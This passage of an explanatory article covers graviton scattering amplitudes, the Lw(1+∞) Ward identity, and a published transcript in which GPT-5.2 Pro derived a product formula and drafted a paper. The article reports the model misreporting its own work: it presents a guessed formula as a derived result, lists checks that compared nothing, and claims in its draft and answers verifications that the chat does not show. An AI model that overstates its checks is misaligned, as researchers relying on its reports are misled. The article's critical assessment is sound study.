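With four outgoing gravitons, two can lie on each side of the average, and then neither product applies. For example, if ω = 1 for all four and z̃ = 0, 1, 7 and 10, the average is 4.5, so gravitons 3 and 4 are both above it. V is still zero and the amplitude is still V̄, but the rule for increasing trees fails.

The cause is the cut that separates graviton 3 from all the others. For every other cut, the side with graviton 4 has the higher average z̃. But graviton 3 alone has z̃ = 7, while the rest average about 3.7. So if only one link connects graviton 3 to the tree, that link must lead to a graviton with a lower z̃, not to graviton 4.

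This leaves eight trees of the 16. In four of them, graviton 3 has more than one link, and the tree is increasing in the usual sense. Their products are 18, 126, 189 and 180, which add up to 513. In the other four, graviton 3 hangs from graviton 1 or 2 by a single link, which contributes 7 + 6 = 13. The other links form increasing trees on gravitons 1, 2 and 4, which contribute (1 + 10) × 9 = 99. These four trees therefore add up to 13 × 99 = 1,287, and the amplitude is

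M(12345) = 513 + 1,287 = 1,800.

The two ways of writing the product formula no longer agree with this value or with each other. Adding up the brackets with higher outgoing gravitons gives 18 × 15 × 3 = 810. Using half the sum of the absolute values gives 18 × 15 × 13 = 3,510. They differ in the factor for graviton 3, because it is above the average and its bracket with the incoming graviton has changed sign. The second version also gives a different result, 18 × 15 × 22 = 5,940, if we leave out graviton 3 instead of graviton 4. An amplitude cannot depend on which graviton we treat as the outlier, so the product cannot be correct here.

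More outgoing gravitons leave more cases uncovered. In a decay into nine gravitons, between one and eight of them can lie above the average, but the product and its mirror image cover only one and eight. In the transcript, GPT-5.2 Pro suggests studying the case of two gravitons above the average next. It expects this to require further inequalities on the averages, so that the sign of a cut again follows from which side the outliers are on. The sum might then run over forests (sets of separate trees, one for each outlier), and a related determinant could evaluate it. The paper does not pursue this idea, and its formula for these decays remains the sum over trees.

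## How does an infinite symmetry generate the amplitudes, and why do theorists care?

The graviton paper starts from a puzzle about self-dual gravity, the simplified theory whose classical solutions contain only positive-helicity waves. In 1976 Roger Penrose showed how to solve its equations in general, and the solutions include many kinds of curved spacetime. Tree amplitudes come from classical solutions, yet physicists said that the theory's tree amplitudes were nonzero only for three or fewer gravitons. Guevara and colleagues ask how such simple amplitudes could encode such complicated spacetimes. They answer that the amplitudes are nonzero for every number of gravitons, and that the symmetry behind Penrose's solutions also generates them in the decay region.

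### Penrose's solutions and the missing amplitudes

A single function φ describes a self-dual spacetime. In suitable coordinates, Einstein's equations reduce to

□φ = (κ/2) {∂_uφ, ∂_wφ},

where κ sets the strength of gravity, u and w are two of the four coordinates, and the curly brackets are the Poisson bracket:

{f, g} = ∂_u f ∂_w g − ∂_w f ∂_u g.

A single plane wave is an exact solution because ∂_uφ and ∂_wφ depend on the same phase, so their Poisson bracket is zero. Two waves interact with a strength proportional to [12]², the graviton vertex from earlier. Miller points out that every self-dual spacetime except flat space has a complex metric in the signature of our own spacetime. The metric can be real in Klein space.

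Penrose avoided solving this equation wave by wave by showing that each self-dual spacetime corresponds to a curved version of twistor space, the space that Witten later used for his conjecture about gluons. We make a curved twistor space by cutting the flat one into two overlapping pieces and gluing them back together with a distortion. The glued space determines the spacetime. The allowed distortions form an infinite-dimensional symmetry called Lw(1+∞).

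At generic momenta the tree amplitudes vanish because the current stays finite as p² goes to zero. The waves therefore distort one another where they overlap but send no new wave out to infinity. Theories with enough symmetry to be exactly solvable are called integrable, and Miller remarks that "the knife of integrability cuts both ways," meaning that the symmetry generates all the solutions but also makes their amplitudes vanish at generic momenta.

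The half-collinear amplitudes remove the contradiction because wave packets that include these momenta produce an outgoing wave for any number of gravitons. Establishing a full match between amplitudes and solutions would also require showing that the amplitudes for all n contain enough information to reconstruct any of Penrose's spacetimes. Guevara and colleagues do not attempt this. They say only that their construction mirrors Penrose's, because both start from something simple and apply the same symmetry.

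Some of the missing variety also appears in the wavefunction, which describes the fields at a fixed time, before the waves have separated. In self-dual theories it is nonzero at tree level even for ordinary momenta. In *All Order Self-Dual Correlators From Symmetries*, Chowdhury and Nagy (2026) prove for the gluon theory that an infinite symmetry determines the wavefunction uniquely for any number of particles. They state that the gravity formulas have the same structure in flat space. The zero amplitudes at generic momenta therefore show only that little of the structure of self-dual spacetimes reaches infinity, not that these spacetimes are trivial.

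### Adding one graviton to a spacetime

The symmetry is easiest to describe without the L. The algebra w(1+∞) consists of functions of u and w, combined with the Poisson bracket. Each function generates a flow that moves the points of the plane around without changing any areas. For two plane waves with spinors λ̃₁ and λ̃₂, the bracket is

{wave 1, wave 2} = −[12] × (wave with spinor λ̃₁ + λ̃₂).

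The L stands for "loop" and means that each function can also depend on z. A spinor λ̃ and a number z also specify a positive-helicity graviton. Every generator of the symmetry therefore corresponds to a graviton, and acting with the generator on a spacetime adds that graviton.

Miller gives the effect of adding a graviton s as a sum over the gravitons already there. In the term for graviton i, we replace λ̃_i by λ̃_i + λ̃_s, as if i had absorbed s, and multiply by [si]/⟨si⟩. We can test this on the three-graviton current that we calculated earlier from the recursion, with z = 1, 0 and 2 and z̃ = 0, 1 and 5. Start with gravitons 1 and 2, whose current is [12]/⟨12⟩, and add graviton 3:

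- If graviton 1 absorbs it, graviton 1 has ω = 2 and z̃ = 2.5, and the current of the pair becomes 3. The factor is [31]/⟨31⟩ = 5.
- If graviton 2 absorbs it, graviton 2 has ω = 2 and z̃ = 3, and the current becomes −6. The factor is [32]/⟨32⟩ = 2.

The total is 5 × 3 + 2 × (−6) = 3, the same as before. The Berends–Giele recursion has a term for every way of splitting the gravitons into two groups, but this rule has only one for each graviton already present.

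### Soft theorems

By Weinberg's soft theorem, adding a graviton s of very low energy multiplies an amplitude by a soft factor, which depends on the momenta but not on how the other particles interact. For half-collinear gravitons, this is the factor we met in the product formula,

S_s = ½ Σ_j |[sj]|,

where j runs over all the other gravitons.

It may seem surprising that soft factors give the exact amplitude when the gravitons are not soft. Weinberg's theorem alone does not explain this. Take the four-graviton decay with outgoing z̃ = 0, 1 and 5, and let graviton 2 have a variable energy ω while gravitons 1 and 3 keep ω = 1. The product formula gives

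M(1234) = (5 + ω) × 4ω = 20ω + 4ω².

Without graviton 2, the amplitude is |[13]| = 5. The soft factor for graviton 2 is 4ω, so Weinberg's theorem gives 20ω. The error is 0.2 percent at ω = 0.01, but at ω = 1 the theorem gives 20 instead of 24. The error arises because graviton 1's factor in the full product is 5 + ω, which includes the bracket with graviton 2.

Further soft theorems supply the higher powers of ω. *Evidence for a New Soft Graviton Theorem* (2014), by Freddy Cachazo and Andrew Strominger, extended Weinberg's result by two orders in the energy, and the last of these terms contains second derivatives with respect to λ̃. *Notes on Conformal Soft Theorems and Recursion Relations in Gravity* (2019) found a tower of soft theorems without an upper end for MHV amplitudes. The shift from λ̃_i to λ̃_i + λ̃_s contains the whole tower, as we can see from its Taylor series:

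f(λ̃_i + λ̃_s) = f + (λ̃_s·∂_i) f + ½ (λ̃_s·∂_i)² f + …

Each term in the series adds one power of the energy of s and corresponds to one soft theorem. The operators (λ̃_s·∂_i)^k come from the generators of Lw(1+∞), so an equation with the complete shift is a Ward identity of this symmetry. The single-minus amplitudes are polynomials within a chamber, so the series stops, in the example after the ω² term.

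### The Ward identity for single-minus amplitudes

Guevara and colleagues write the identity as

M(1…n) = ½ Σ_{i≠s} |[si]| M_ŝ⁽ⁱ⁾,

where M_ŝ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the amplitude without graviton s, with λ̃_i replaced by λ̃_i + λ̃_s. Before making the shift, we use momentum conservation to remove λ̃_n from the smaller amplitude, so the term with i = n leaves it unchanged.

We add graviton 1 to the same decay and set every outgoing ω to 1. Graviton 4 has ω = −3 and z̃ = 2. Without graviton 1, the amplitude is |[23]|, which equals 4 before any shift.

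If graviton 2 absorbs graviton 1, it has ω = 2 and z̃ = 0.5, so |[23]| becomes 2 × 4.5 = 9. If graviton 3 absorbs it, graviton 3 has ω = 2 and z̃ = 2.5, and |[23]| becomes 2 × 1.5 = 3. For graviton 4 the value stays at 4. The brackets |[12]|, |[13]| and |[14]| are 1, 5 and 6, so

M(1234) = ½ (1 × 9 + 5 × 3 + 6 × 4) = 24.

Adding graviton 2 last gives ½ (1 × 9 + 4 × 6 + 3 × 5), which is also 24. This sum includes the 4 that Weinberg's theorem does not account for.

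The factor ½|[si]| comes from the iε. In the identity for MHV amplitudes, the corresponding factor is [si]²/(p_si² + iε), where p_si = p_s + p_i. At generic momenta this equals [si]/⟨si⟩, as in the rule for spacetimes. At ⟨si⟩ = 0, the iε adds the term −(i/2)|[si]| δ(⟨si⟩), whose delta function aligns the new graviton with the others. The stripped amplitude omits the delta function and the −i, which leaves ½|[si]|.

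The ordinary part, [si]/⟨si⟩, has to cancel, or the amplitude would not vanish when z_s differs from the other z's. The other z's are equal, so the terms have the same denominator and we only need to add the numerators [si] M_ŝ⁽ⁱ⁾. In the example these are −1 × 9, −5 × 3 and 6 × 4, which add up to zero.

### The induction

Guevara and colleagues use induction to show that the identity generates the product formula for every n. They start from M(123) = |[12]|, which the symmetries of flat spacetime fix up to normalization. They then assume that the product formula holds for n − 1 gravitons, insert it into the right-hand side of the Ward identity, and split the sum into two parts. One part contains the outgoing gravitons with higher z̃ than s, and the other contains those with lower z̃ together with the incoming graviton. Each part equals the full product for n gravitons, so half their sum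 does too.

The five-graviton decay with outgoing z̃ = 0, 1, 2 and 9 shows how this happens. Its amplitude is 12 × 9 × 7 = 756. If we add graviton 1 last, the gravitons with higher z̃ are 2, 3 and 4, and their terms are

- 1 × 140 = 140 = 756 − 616
- 2 × 128 = 256 = 616 − 360
- 9 × 40 = 360 = 360 − 0.

When we add the three lines, 616 and 360 cancel and only 756 remains. A sum of this kind is said to telescope.

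The intermediate numbers are products too. We start from 12 × 9 × 7, where 12 is the sum of graviton 1's brackets with gravitons 2, 3 and 4. After graviton 2's term, we subtract its bracket with graviton 1, which is 1, from both the 12 and graviton 2's factor of 9. This gives 11 × 8 × 7 = 616. After graviton 3's term, we subtract 2 from both the 11 and the 7, which gives 9 × 8 × 5 = 360. The last step reduces the first factor to zero.

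No outgoing graviton has a lower z̃ than graviton 1, so the other part of the sum contains only the incoming graviton's term, 12 × 63 = 756. When there are gravitons with lower z̃, their terms telescope similarly. The ordinary [si]/⟨si⟩ terms cancel in general because the two parts are equal and [si] is negative for every graviton in one part and positive in the other.

### What the derivation assumes

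Guevara and colleagues derive the formula from symmetry under two assumptions. The first is that the Ward identity for MHV amplitudes also holds for single-minus ones, and the second is that the amplitude is analytic within each chamber, so that a single smooth expression describes it there. A shift by a large λ̃_s could carry the smaller amplitude across a wall, so they prove the formula for ω_s much smaller than the other ω's and extend it to the rest of the chamber by analyticity.

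The product formula does not depend on these assumptions, because the Berends–Giele recursion gives it without them. The recursion's sum over trees shows directly that the amplitude is a polynomial in each chamber of the decay region. Together with the algebra of the induction, this sum also proves that the amplitudes there satisfy the Ward identity. We need the assumptions only to derive the amplitudes from the symmetry alone, without diagrams.

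### Outside the decay region

Guevara and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not know whether the symmetry can determine the amplitudes outside the decay region. The difficulty is the extra walls, where the bracket of a group of gravitons changes sign.

The problem appears in the decay with outgoing z̃ = 0, 1, 7 and 10, which has two gravitons above the average. Graviton 1 has a variable energy ω₁, and the other outgoing gravitons have ω = 1. For small ω₁, the Ward identity gives an amplitude of 1,296ω₁, which matches the sum over trees. There is a wall at ω₁ = 3/11, where the average z̃ of gravitons 1 and 3 equals the average of all four. Beyond the wall, the sum over trees gives 1,107ω₁ + 693ω₁². At ω₁ = 1 the amplitude is therefore 1,800, while 1,296ω₁ would give 1,296.

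If we add graviton 3 last, we can raise its energy from zero to 1 without crossing a wall, and the identity then gives 1,800. So the symmetry can produce at least some amplitudes outside the decay region, if we add the right graviton last.

With more gravitons, there may be no suitable one to make soft. Suppose that five outgoing gravitons have excesses ω(z̃ − z̃_n) of 2, 2, 2, −3 and −3. Two positive gravitons and one negative one have a total excess of 1, while one positive and one negative have a total of −1. If we made a positive graviton soft, its excess would go to zero and these two totals would become equal, so one of them would have to change sign. If we made a negative graviton soft, the totals for one positive graviton with and without it, −1 and 2, would also become equal, so again one would have to change sign. No outgoing graviton can become soft without crossing a possible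 wall, so the argument used in the decay region cannot begin here. Some other use of the symmetry might still work.

### The same symmetry in MHV amplitudes

The Ward identity came from work on MHV amplitudes, which belong to Einstein gravity but not to its self-dual part. In *Generating Hodges' Graviton MHV Formula with an Lw(1+∞) Ward Identity*, Guevara, Himwich and Miller (2025) proved that the symmetry generates Hodges' determinant for any number of gravitons, starting from the three-graviton amplitude. Their recursion adds one positive-helicity graviton at a time and sums over all the gravitons already present, including the two with negative helicity. Their proof uses the matrix-tree theorem to write the determinant as a sum over sets of three separate trees.

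Guevara, Himwich and Miller's recursion shifts only one graviton in each term, whereas older recursions shift at least two, so momentum is not conserved at each step. They therefore generate only the stripped amplitude and multiply it by the momentum-conserving delta functions at the end. They could obtain two of the four delta functions from the symmetry, those that make the λ̃'s add up to zero, but found no natural way to obtain the two that make the products z_iλ̃_i add up to zero. Single-minus amplitudes do not have this difficulty because the second pair of conditions follows from the first when all the z's are equal.

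Since the symmetry comes from the self-dual theory, one would expect it to generate that theory's amplitudes, but a footnote in the 2025 paper notes that these "vanish at tree level". The 2026 paper fills this gap with the half-collinear amplitudes, so the symmetry now generates examples with one minus graviton as well as two.

### How this could help with quantum gravity

OpenAI called the result "a small step" towards reconciling quantum mechanics with general relativity. Any help would be indirect, through what the result shows about the symmetry and about self-dual gravity, because tree amplitudes contain only classical physics. The infinities that make gravity hard to quantize come from loops, and the new formulas do not change them.

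Quantum self-dual gravity is much simpler than quantum Einstein gravity. Its amplitudes have no contributions beyond one loop, and its one-loop all-plus amplitudes are finite and equal to those of Einstein gravity. Guevara and colleagues consider a complete solution of the theory "conceivably within reach". Miller notes, however, that the one-loop formula for any number of gravitons, which Bern, Dixon and two co-authors proposed in 1998, is still a conjecture. Theorists hope that Lw(1+∞) will explain these amplitudes, and the tree-level result gives them a simpler case for studying how the symmetry acts on individual gravitons.

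Solving self-dual gravity would still not give us a theory of our universe. Self-dual gravity is not unitary, which means its probabilities need not add up to 1. It also lacks the interactions that produce MHV amplitudes and all amplitudes with more minus gravitons.

The symmetry extends beyond the self-dual theory. In tree amplitudes of Einstein gravity, it governs what happens when the angle bracket of a positive-helicity graviton with another graviton goes to zero, whatever the other particles are, as long as they couple to gravity in the simplest way. But Miller reports recent work that found the same symmetry in every four-dimensional conformal field theory. These theories look the same at all length scales and need not contain gravity, so finding Lw(1+∞) in a theory is not enough to show that we can learn something specific about quantum gravity from the symmetry.

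Theorists are also interested because of celestial holography, a program that tries to describe four-dimensional scattering with a theory on the two-dimensional sphere of directions in the sky. The variable z is a coordinate on this sphere, and the Ward identity looks like an equation in a two-dimensional theory because it merges the new graviton with one existing graviton at a time. Miller explains that theorists had looked for a two-dimensional description of classical self-dual gravity for decades, but such a theory had no scattering to reproduce because all the tree amplitudes were zero. The half-collinear amplitudes give it classical scattering to reproduce.

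Serrani and Skvortsov apply this idea to theories with massless particles of spin greater than 2. They show that every self-dual theory has nonzero tree amplitudes in Klein space or for complex momenta. One such theory is chiral higher-spin gravity, which contains massless particles of all spins. Earlier work had proposed a two-dimensional counterpart for it with nonzero correlation functions, the two-dimensional analogue of amplitudes, which was hard to reconcile with the theory's amplitudes all seeming to vanish. Serrani and Skvortsov call the nonzero amplitudes the missing ingredient for the proposal, though they have not yet shown that the amplitudes and correlation functions agree.

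## What did GPT-5.2 Pro do, and what did the physicists do?

In a chat that OpenAI published alongside the graviton paper, GPT-5.2 Pro derived the general recursion and the product formula, and then drafted the paper. The user supplied the gluon paper as a template, the starting equation and the tests that the answer should pass, and redirected the model at a few important points. The chat does not contain the derivation from Lw(1+∞) symmetry, so we know much less about who did what in that part.

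### Twelve prompts

The transcript is a 110-page printout dated 28 February 2026, four days before the paper appeared. The LaTeX source of the gluon paper fills most of the first 28 pages. The user's name does not appear, but the prompts come from someone who knew the gluon calculation well, presumably one of the authors. For each answer, the printout shows how long the model worked but not its reasoning.

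| What the user asked for | Thinking time | What the model returned |
|---|---|---|
| Read the gluon paper, above all its two appendices | 30m 32s | a summary of both derivations |
| Generalize it to gravity | 19m 16s | a guess, the sum over all spanning trees |
| "go ahead" | 31m 21s | the same sum, now as a result |
| Do the general case first | 34m 34s | a recursion for all half-collinear momenta |
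| Verify the on-shell step | 26m 40s | a derivation of V − V̄ |
| Work out examples | 35m 26s | formulas for three, four and five gravitons |
| Take the "next natural step" | 30m 27s | the tree sum for decays, and a correction of the guess |
| Apply the matrix-tree theorem | 26m 38s | an explanation of why it does not apply |
| Look for a more restricted regime | 19m 50s | the outlier condition and the product formula |
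| Write the paper | 36m 33s | a full draft in LaTeX |
| Go straight to the restricted regime | 17m 32s | a second draft |
| Add a section on MHV amplitudes | 20m 14s | the section |

GPT-5.2 Pro thought for a total of 4 hours 51 minutes across the ten answers up to the first draft, and the last two answers brought the total to 5 hours 29 minutes. It had the product formula after about 4 hours 15 minutes. These times don't include the time the user spent reading the answers and deciding what to ask next.

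### What the user supplied

In the first prompt, the user asked the model to understand the gluon paper's appendices "to the maximum precision". The appendices contain the solution of the gluon recursion and the master identity, which turns products of nearly infinite fractions into delta functions. The model summarized both and pointed out two places where it is easy to make mistakes, one of which is the factor of 2π that comes from normalizing delta functions to area 2π.

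In the next prompt, the user set the task, writing that there were "two key changes but the manipulations are the same", and gave both changes explicitly. The first was the Berends–Giele recursion for gravitons, which uses unordered sets instead of ordered lists and squares the bracket [A,B]. The second was a new set of tests. A graviton amplitude has no color relations to satisfy, but it should be the same for every ordering of the particles and obey Weinberg's soft theorem. The user ended the prompt with the encouragement "You are a brilliant theoretical physicist."

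This was a large part of the physics, because everything that distinguishes gravitons from gluons in this problem enters through the recursion. The remaining work was to solve it, and the gluon paper also outlined how to do that: find the solution at generic momenta, correct it where the momenta align, take the last particle on-shell, and look for a region where most of the terms vanish.

### A wrong formula that passed the tests

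In its first attempt, the model skipped most of these steps. It proposed that in decay kinematics the amplitude is the sum over all spanning trees on all n gravitons, with weight |[ij]| for each link, and noted that the matrix-tree theorem would turn this sum into a determinant. In what it called an "important honesty note", it wrote that the formula was only a plausible target and that proving it would require the on-shell calculation.

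The user replied "go ahead", and GPT-5.2 Pro presented the same formula as the result of the calculation. Near ⟨ij⟩ = 0, the weight of each link has an ordinary part and a part proportional to |[ij]|δ(⟨ij⟩). GPT-5.2 Pro kept only the delta-function part for every link and claimed that the causality argument from the gluon paper removes everything else. That claim is wrong because the ordinary parts also contribute, and the step functions that determine which trees count come from combining the two parts.

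The model's formula fails even for three gravitons. In the example from the first section, the brackets [12], [23] and [31] were all −24 and the stripped amplitude was 24. Three gravitons have three spanning trees with two links each, so the formula gives 3 × 24² = 1,728 instead of 24. For any n, it has one bracket too many, because a tree on n gravitons has n − 1 links and the amplitude has degree n − 2.

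The formula nevertheless passed both of the user's tests. It treats all gravitons alike, so it does not depend on their order. When graviton 1 has very low energy, the largest terms come from trees in which a single link attaches it to the rest, and these add up to Σ|[1i]| times the formula for the other gravitons. This matched the soft theorem in the user's prompt, which lacked the correct version's factor of ½. A soft theorem also determines only how the amplitude changes when one adds a graviton, so checking against it could not reveal that the formula starts from the wrong three-graviton amplitude. The "low-point checks" listed in the answer only evaluated the formula for small n, without comparing the results with anything.

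In the same answer, the model did give a correct and useful proof that the sum over spanning trees with weights [ij]/⟨ij⟩ solves the graviton recursion at generic momenta. The proof relies on an identity for the squared total momentum, which the published paper includes and proves in the same way.

### The general case

The model now offered to prove that V vanishes in decays. The user instead told it to begin outside the decay region, calling this "the first step", which sent the model back to the part of the calculation it had skipped. The user did not mention that the boxed formula was wrong, and it is unclear whether they had noticed.

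The answer contains nearly all the structure of the general solution: the contact terms, the sums V and V̄ with their step functions, the preamplitudes, and the division of the gravitons into blocks. Most of the answer translates the gluon paper piece by piece. This works because the model's identity for trees replaces the gluon paper's identity for chains.

The one remaining mistake was that the model summed over divisions of all n gravitons, including the one with negative helicity. Momentum conservation makes the λ̃ spinors of all n gravitons add up to zero, so if a link separates them into groups A and B, then λ̃_B = −λ̃_A and [A,B] = 0. Every step function would then be evaluated at zero, where it has no definite value.

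The user next asked for an explicit check of the formula V − V̄, which describes what happens when the last graviton goes on-shell. This required the model to treat graviton n separately from the others, as in the gluon appendix. In the following answer, the model correctly wrote the recursion as a sum over the n − 1 plus gravitons but did not mention the change.

That answer also gave formulas for three, four and five gravitons, which agree with those in the paper. From the four-graviton formula, the model worked out the soft limit and found a factor of ½ that was missing from the version in the physicist's prompt. The model had earlier accepted the same prompt without objection. It suggested removing the ½ by multiplying all the amplitudes by 2, but this would double both sides of the equation and leave the ½ in place. Removing it would take a factor of 2 for each graviton. The physicist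 later accepted the ½ and told the model to include it in the draft.

For five gravitons, the model only sketched the soft limit and wrote that it had confirmed the result numerically. The transcript contains no numbers or code from this check.

### Finding the product formula

After the general case, the user asked for the "next natural step", which the model had described as finding a region where the recursion collapses. The model reused the gluon paper's condition that one particle decays into all the others, and extended the proof that V = 0 from ordered lists to spanning trees. The amplitude was then V̄, a single sum over trees in which all the links agree.

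At the end of this answer the model withdrew its first formula, explaining that the plain sum over trees ignored the step functions and would hold only in a "special sub-chamber" where they all equal 1. No such region exists if there are three or more outgoing gravitons with different z̃'s. A graviton whose z̃ is neither the highest nor the lowest is attached by a single link to a graviton with a higher z̃ in some trees, and to one with a lower z̃ in others. The link's step function equals 1 in the first case only if the graviton's z̃ is below the average of the rest, and in the second case only if it is above. These conditions cannot both hold, so some trees always drop out of the sum.

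The user then asked the model to simplify the sum with the matrix-tree theorem. The model declined and correctly explained that the value of a link depends on the rest of the tree. Guevara and colleagues give this obstacle as their motivation for the outlier condition. The model added that a determinant might reappear in some very constrained regions, but did not identify one.

The user then asked whether V̄ would simplify in any regime with more conditions than decay kinematics, which was the most productive question in the chat. The user suggested "a particular ordering of the zbar" as an example and asked for precision.

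For gravitons, ordering the z̃'s is not much of a restriction, since one can always number them from lowest to highest. The model found the condition that matters, a single outgoing graviton above the weighted average, and used the directed matrix-tree theorem to prove the product formula. It also gave the mirror case and wrote out the results for four, five and six gravitons. It incorrectly described its condition as the ordering the user had suggested, though it had found the condition itself.

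The work took just under 20 minutes of thinking time, one of the shortest periods in the chat. Much of the difficulty was already gone because the sum was explicit, the model had just explained what prevented it from being a determinant, and the user had asked it to look for conditions that would remove that obstacle.

### Writing the paper

The user asked GPT-5.2 Pro for a new version of the gluon paper with gravitons in place of gluons. In three further messages, apparently sent while the model was working, the user asked it to follow the gluon paper's notation and algebra as closely as possible, use the outlier condition, leave most of the introduction for later, and mark any uncertain step in red.

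The model put the subleading soft theorem, which gives the first correction to Weinberg's result, in red. The draft also included a statement in red that the model had checked the theorem against the recursion, but no such check is visible in the chat. The formula is right. It is the second term in the Taylor series of the Lw(1+∞) Ward identity, and for the four-graviton decay in the previous section it gives the 4ω² that Weinberg's theorem leaves out.

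The user asked for two revisions. One was to drop the separate discussion of general decays and go straight to the region with one outlier, using the five-graviton formula as a motivating example. The other was to add a review of MHV amplitudes, to introduce spanning trees in a setting readers already knew. The model wrote both, and the printout ends with the review.

### What changed before publication

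Much of the draft remains in the published paper. The definitions of V, V̄ and the preamplitudes are the same, as are the recursion, the appendix that derives it, and the steps of the proof in the decay region. Some sentences are nearly unchanged.

The published paper also contains much that is not in the chat. The introduction now starts from the puzzle about Penrose's solutions. The derivation from Lw(1+∞) comes before the recursion and has its own appendix. The paper also gives a symmetric formula for four gravitons and a version of the general solution that does not refer back to smaller cases. The review of MHV amplitudes is now in an appendix and omits most of the earlier details about Hodges' determinant.

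The draft is more complete than the final text in one place. To show that the sign of [n,A] depends only on whether A contains the outlier, the model added up the gravitons' excesses over the average. In the final text, Guevara and colleagues state the result without this calculation and write that "one can convince oneself" of it.

The physics error that is easiest to find in the draft concerns the prefactor, which multiplies M and restores the dependence on helicity. The gluon paper gives its prefactor in terms of an arbitrary reference spinor r. With the minus gluon as number n, it is

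⟨rn⟩ⁿ⁺¹ / (⟨r1⟩⟨r2⟩⋯⟨r,n−1⟩).

For gravitons, the draft has the square of this expression, while the published paper has

⟨rn⟩ⁿ⁺³ / (⟨r1⟩³⟨r2⟩³⋯⟨r,n−1⟩³).

We can test them by changing λ and λ̃ without changing the momentum. If we multiply a graviton's λ by t and divide its λ̃ by t, the amplitude must be multiplied by t⁻⁴ for a plus graviton and by t⁴ for a minus graviton. The prefactor supplies part of this scaling, and the delta functions δ(⟨an⟩) supply the rest, each contributing a factor of 1/t when we rescale either of its two gravitons. The remaining delta functions and M depend only on the products ⟨ri⟩λ̃_i, which do not change.

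| | Power of t for a plus graviton | Power of t for the minus graviton |
|---|---|---|
| Required | −4 | 4 |
| Draft | −2 − 1 = −3 | 2(n + 1) − (n − 1) = n + 3 |
| Published paper | −3 − 1 = −4 | (n + 3) − (n − 1) = 4 |

The published prefactor is correct and the draft's is not. The error comes from the model's assumption, much earlier in the chat, that the graviton prefactor was the square of the gluon one. A graviton has twice a gluon's helicity, so squaring would be right only if the prefactor supplied all of the scaling. The delta functions supply some of it, and each theory has only one set of them. The user did not comment on the error, and the second draft repeats it.

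The error does not affect the formulas for M. The calculation uses a frame in which one can choose r so that every ⟨ri⟩ equals 1, which makes both prefactors equal 1.

The published paper has a smaller mistake at the same point. According to a footnote, M has weight n − 1 in r, so doubling r multiplies M by 2ⁿ⁻¹. But M consists of products of n − 2 brackets, and in a general frame each bracket contains r twice, so the weight is 2n − 4, which equals n − 1 only for n = 3. The weight 2n − 4 also makes the full amplitude independent of r.

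### How OpenAI described the work

When OpenAI announced the graviton paper, it wrote that GPT-5.2 Pro solved the problem with a "beautiful and surprising technique", the directed matrix-tree theorem, and also produced "an excellent preliminary draft". The transcript supports the claim that the model found the solution and wrote the draft. It is less clear that the technique was surprising, because theorists already used the ordinary matrix-tree theorem to get Hodges' determinant from a sum over trees, and the model mentioned that theorem in its first answer about gravity. The directed version was new to this problem, but the product formula does not depend on it. The outlier condition was a more important discovery, and OpenAI's announcement does not mention it.

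OpenAI also left out most of what the physicists did. It said that they gave the model the gluon paper and asked it to construct the corresponding amplitudes in gravity. It did not mention that they also gave the model the graviton recursion, which was the starting point for everything else, or that they redirected it after it had put a wrong formula in a box.

According to the announcement, much of the time after the gluon result went into confirming derivations, checking consistency and writing up, rather than generating conjectures. This is plausible, since the two papers appeared about three weeks apart and the model spent five and a half hours thinking in the published chat. But the chat shows almost none of the physicists' checking, and some of those weeks must have gone into the symmetry derivation, which was new research. OpenAI also claimed that the extension would have taken human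 authors "considerable time", but as far as the published record shows, nobody tried it without the model for comparison.

### What is missing from the record

The transcript that OpenAI described as the "initial exchange" comes from more than one chat. After the answer with the general recursion, a line in the printout shows that the chat branched from another one, called "Branch · GR FROM SCRATCH". Branching copies a conversation up to a chosen point and continues it separately, so the first four exchanges come from an earlier chat, which, judging by its name, was itself a branch. The other continuations could contain failed attempts, better answers or nothing of interest. Without them, we can't tell how often the model would reach the product formula from the same start.

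Some of the chat's material also seems to come from outside it. The user's recursion has the number 68.6 in a hidden LaTeX comment, which looks like an equation number from a much longer document. The model's first answer ends with a list of references under the heading "max 3", although no visible prompt sets such a limit. The chat belonged to a ChatGPT project, a folder that can have its own standing instructions, and the limit may have come from those instructions.

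OpenAI had already reported on 13 February, when it presented the gluon paper, that the extension to gravitons existed. The published chat and the one it branched from both have identifiers beginning with a number that, read as a standard computer timestamp, gives 17 February. If these numbers record when the chats began, there must have been an earlier derivation. "From scratch" might then mean that the user was repeating the calculation in a clean chat, perhaps already knowing some of the answer. The model would still have derived the answer, since it does not appear in the prompts, but the user's well-aimed questions might have been guided by the earlier result.

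The only account of the symmetry derivation is OpenAI's statement that the physicists found the amplitudes consistent with the symmetry after "further interaction with GPT‑5.2 Pro". The physicists could have thought of looking for the symmetry themselves. The gluon paper, which the user pasted into the first prompt, already predicted that the results would transform under Lw(1+∞), and Guevara had co-written the 2025 paper that used the same Ward identity for MHV amplitudes. Either the physicists or GPT‑5.2 Pro could have worked out the detailed algebra, in which the sums telescope.

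Guevara and colleagues write that GPT-5.2 Pro and "a new OpenAI internal model" both "played a significant role at all stages of this project". They do not specify what the internal model did, although the gluon paper specified what each model did. Only GPT-5.2 Pro appears in the transcript, and OpenAI's announcement of the graviton paper does not mention the internal model.

### Derivation or routine extension?

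The transcript supports saying that GPT-5.2 Pro derived some parts of the result, and that for other parts it carried out a well-posed extension of existing work.

The general recursion is closer to an extension. The user supplied the equation, and the method came from the gluon paper. The model still had to find the right replacement for each ingredient and prove the identity for trees. This is skilled work, but a specialist with the gluon paper would have known what to try. The model went wrong when it departed from that paper's method.

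The product formula is better described as a discovery by the model. The gluon paper has no counterpart to the outlier condition, and translating its product directly to gravitons gives wrong answers. The user asked for a special regime without saying what it was, and suggested an ordering that would not have been enough. The model found the condition and proved that it works. But it was the user who decided to keep looking for a special case after the model explained why the matrix-tree theorem fails.

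Before they involved GPT-5.2, the physicists had already doubted that single-minus gluon amplitudes vanish and found a way to calculate them. This step made the project possible, and neither description covers it.

4gravitons' *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You’d Like* (2026), a blog post by a physicist who works on amplitudes, compares the AI's role in the gluon paper with that of Guevara as a Master's student, whom the blogger had helped to mentor. In that earlier project, senior researchers had noticed something unusual and obtained some messy results, and Guevara, a newcomer eager for a project, put them into a general form. The blogger complained that the gluon paper made it hard to tell how much the AI had done. For gravitons, the transcript partly resolves this. It also suggests a different kind of student project, in which the supervisor hands over a finished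 calculation and asks for the next case, and the student returns with that case, some errors, and a formula that the supervisor had not asked for by name.

A student who did this would normally be an author of the paper. The graviton paper lists Kevin Weil as an author on behalf of OpenAI, as the gluon paper does, but does not list GPT-5.2 Pro. Weil is a vice president of the company and, according to the Harvard Gazette, leads its science initiative. The model's draft had the same list of authors, copied from the gluon paper.

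## How was the result checked, and how have physicists received it?

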